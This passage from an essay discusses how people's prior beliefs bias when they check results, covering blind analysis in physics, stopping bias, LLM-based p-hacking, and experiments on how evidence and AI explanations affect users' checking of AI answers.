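The record of first answers is more useful to someone other than the person who gave them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that acceptance alone doesn't show whether a user relied on the AI or already agreed with it. With first answers on file, a hospital could identify the cases where physician and AI agreed from the start and send a random sample of them to a second physician. It could also send disagreements to someone who hasn't committed to an answer, as the hybrid confirmation tree does.

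### Hiding the result until the check is finished

Beliefs affect when people stop checking as well as whether they start. A researcher who gets an unexpected result looks for a bug in her program, fixes the one she finds and runs the program again. If the result now looks right, she stops, although there may be other bugs. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes the routine as "Keep searching and fixing until the agreement is acceptable".

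Stopping bias occurs when researchers stop looking for errors once their result is close to the accepted figure. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, think it is probably the most common bias in their field. In their classic example, four measurements of the speed of light from the 1930s and around 1940 agreed with one another but were about 17 kilometres per second below the later value, perhaps because of this bias. Klein and Roodman also found that new measurements of four quantities in particle physics, such as the lifetime of the neutron, tended to fall closer to the earlier published average than to the modern value. They caution that a hidden flaw in shared techniques would also produce this pattern.

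MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), a psychologist and a physicist, urged other sciences to adopt blind analysis, a remedy physicists had developed. A computer disguises the results while the researchers choose their methods and debug their programs. It may add random noise or a constant error, or scramble the labels on the groups. The researchers see the real results only after they have settled the analysis. According to Stanford News (2015), they can do more analysis afterward, but they have to report it as "post-blind" and therefore less credible.

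A particle physicist describes how this works in practice in a comment on the forum post *Error detection bias in research*. The physicist's program added the same unknown random number to every result. Suppose the number is 4 and the program shows 7. The researcher can't tell that the real result is 3, so she doesn't know whether it is surprising. If she changes a line of code and the program then shows 5, she knows the line matters, but not whether the change brought the result closer to what she expected. She therefore has to decide whether the code is right by reading and testing it.

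Suppose 20 of 100 analyses contain bugs, and half of those bugs produce surprising results. Another 10 results are surprising but correct. A researcher who checks only the surprising results makes 20 checks and finds 10 bugs, leaving 10 among the results she expected. If she can't see the results and checks 20 analyses at random, she finds about 4. Blinding removes surprise as a clue, so she must check far more analyses to benefit from it. If she checks all 100 before seeing the results, she finds every bug but does five times as many checks.

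This remedy meets the test well in principle, because a researcher can't check an agreeing result less carefully if she doesn't know it agrees. How much it helps in practice is less clear. MacCoun and Perlmutter wrote that future research should establish how well the various methods of blinding work.

Blinding doesn't guarantee a correct result either. The physicist on the forum completed the blind analysis, got a review committee's permission to see the result, and found that it matched expectations. A question at the thesis defence then led to the discovery of a sign error in the code, which had little effect on the result. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023), a critical history, describes a team that apparently published an analysis despite knowing it was wrong, because the analysis had been done blind. In another case, hiding whether a result was positive or negative made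 its errors harder to assess. Blinding also has the practical drawback of needing a second party to manage the data, according to Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*.

AI-assisted analysis has the same weakness as a hand-written program, and AI makes it quicker to exploit. An analyst who believes that a training scheme raised wages can ask an AI to analyse the data, object to the method if the answer is no, and accept the result if the answer is yes. She may not notice that she has checked only the answer she disagreed with. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes researchers who reword a prompt or change a model's settings until they get a significant result. It proposes committing to an analysis before the model that will run it is available, so that nobody can try the analysis on that model first.

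Blind analysis would let the analyst keep improving the method. The AI could write the code and run it on simulated data with a known answer, while a separate program hid the estimate it produced on the real data. She would decide which people to exclude and how to measure wages before seeing whether the scheme had worked. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) uses a version of this in which AI agents develop the analysis without the data that could contain the signal. They then run it on a random 10% of those data, and a person reviews the draft and the partial results before the agents use the full set.

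Blinding can guard against the AI's expectations or the user's. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) removed names from data so that a language model couldn't draw on what it remembered about them, which changed 16% of its top 20 predictions of drug targets in cancer. But the person reading the list could still see whether it fit her expectations. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) prompted coding agents to take an anti-immigration view before analysing data on immigration and social policy. The agents chose different methods, but their overall estimates and conclusions didn't shift, whereas those of biased human analysts had. On that evidence, the person who decides when to stop may need blinding more than the AI does.

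Klein and Roodman note that none of their techniques works when people judge items one at a time by eye, and most chatbot use is like that. A traveller can't add a random number to "you don't need a visa", but she could decide before reading the answer to look up the consulate's page and go by what it says. Or she could ask a friend to look up the rule without telling him her own view or the chatbot's answer. Checkers' judgments do seem to depend on what they see. In the study of AI writers, the first auditors of some disputed numbers could read attached instructions for recomputing them. Others who audited the same numbers without the instructions disagreed with 17 of the 40 errors that the first audit had reported.

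### Making checks cheaper

A user who accepts agreeing answers because checking isn't worth the trouble might check more of them if it took less time. By the earlier rule, halving the time a check takes halves the minimum error rate that justifies it. That minimum could then fall below the error rate for agreeing answers. The gain disappears if the quicker check also catches only half as many errors.

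Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to help people check AI answers. They gave 162 people 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, and made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, one saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and one read another AI's explanation of the answer. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published averages, so they are approximate.

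| | Full article | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| Judgements that were right | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |

Overall accuracy was nearly as high with the explanations as with the passages or the full article, and the differences could be due to chance. But people who read the explanations accepted far too many answers and caught clearly fewer of the wrong ones. Compared with the full article, explanations cut both the time spent and the share of errors caught by about 45%. If time were the only drawback of checking, explanations would therefore give people no more reason to check an agreeing answer than the full article does. The passages cut the time by 28% without reducing the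 share of errors caught, so a person who would check the full article only when the risk of error was above 10% should check the passages whenever it was above about 7%. However, the passages also led people to reject more right answers.

The explanations may have done badly because Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would say whether it thought each answer was right, but had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Participants therefore got what seemed to be an independent second opinion that nearly always agreed. An explanation that argued both for and against the answer might do better, as debate did for some judges. Passages can also leave out what matters, so people did best with the whole text when an answer summarised several parts of an article. For the traveller, a passage that the chatbot chose because it resembles the answer is also narrower evidence than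 a balanced set of search results.

Users can treat even good supporting evidence as a substitute for checking an answer. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which both explanations and sources made users less willing to ask follow-up questions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display showing a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

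These experiments don't show whether making answers easier to check would lead people to check the ones they agree with. Irons and colleagues picked unfamiliar topics so that people would have to use the evidence, and they excluded participants who mostly didn't open it. Outside an experiment, a user who already agrees with an answer may not open even a short passage. To find out, researchers could record people's beliefs first, make opening the passage optional, and vary how long it takes to read. If shorter passages were opened more often only when the AI contradicted people, then easier checking would widen the gap between how often people check answers they disagree with and answers they agree with.
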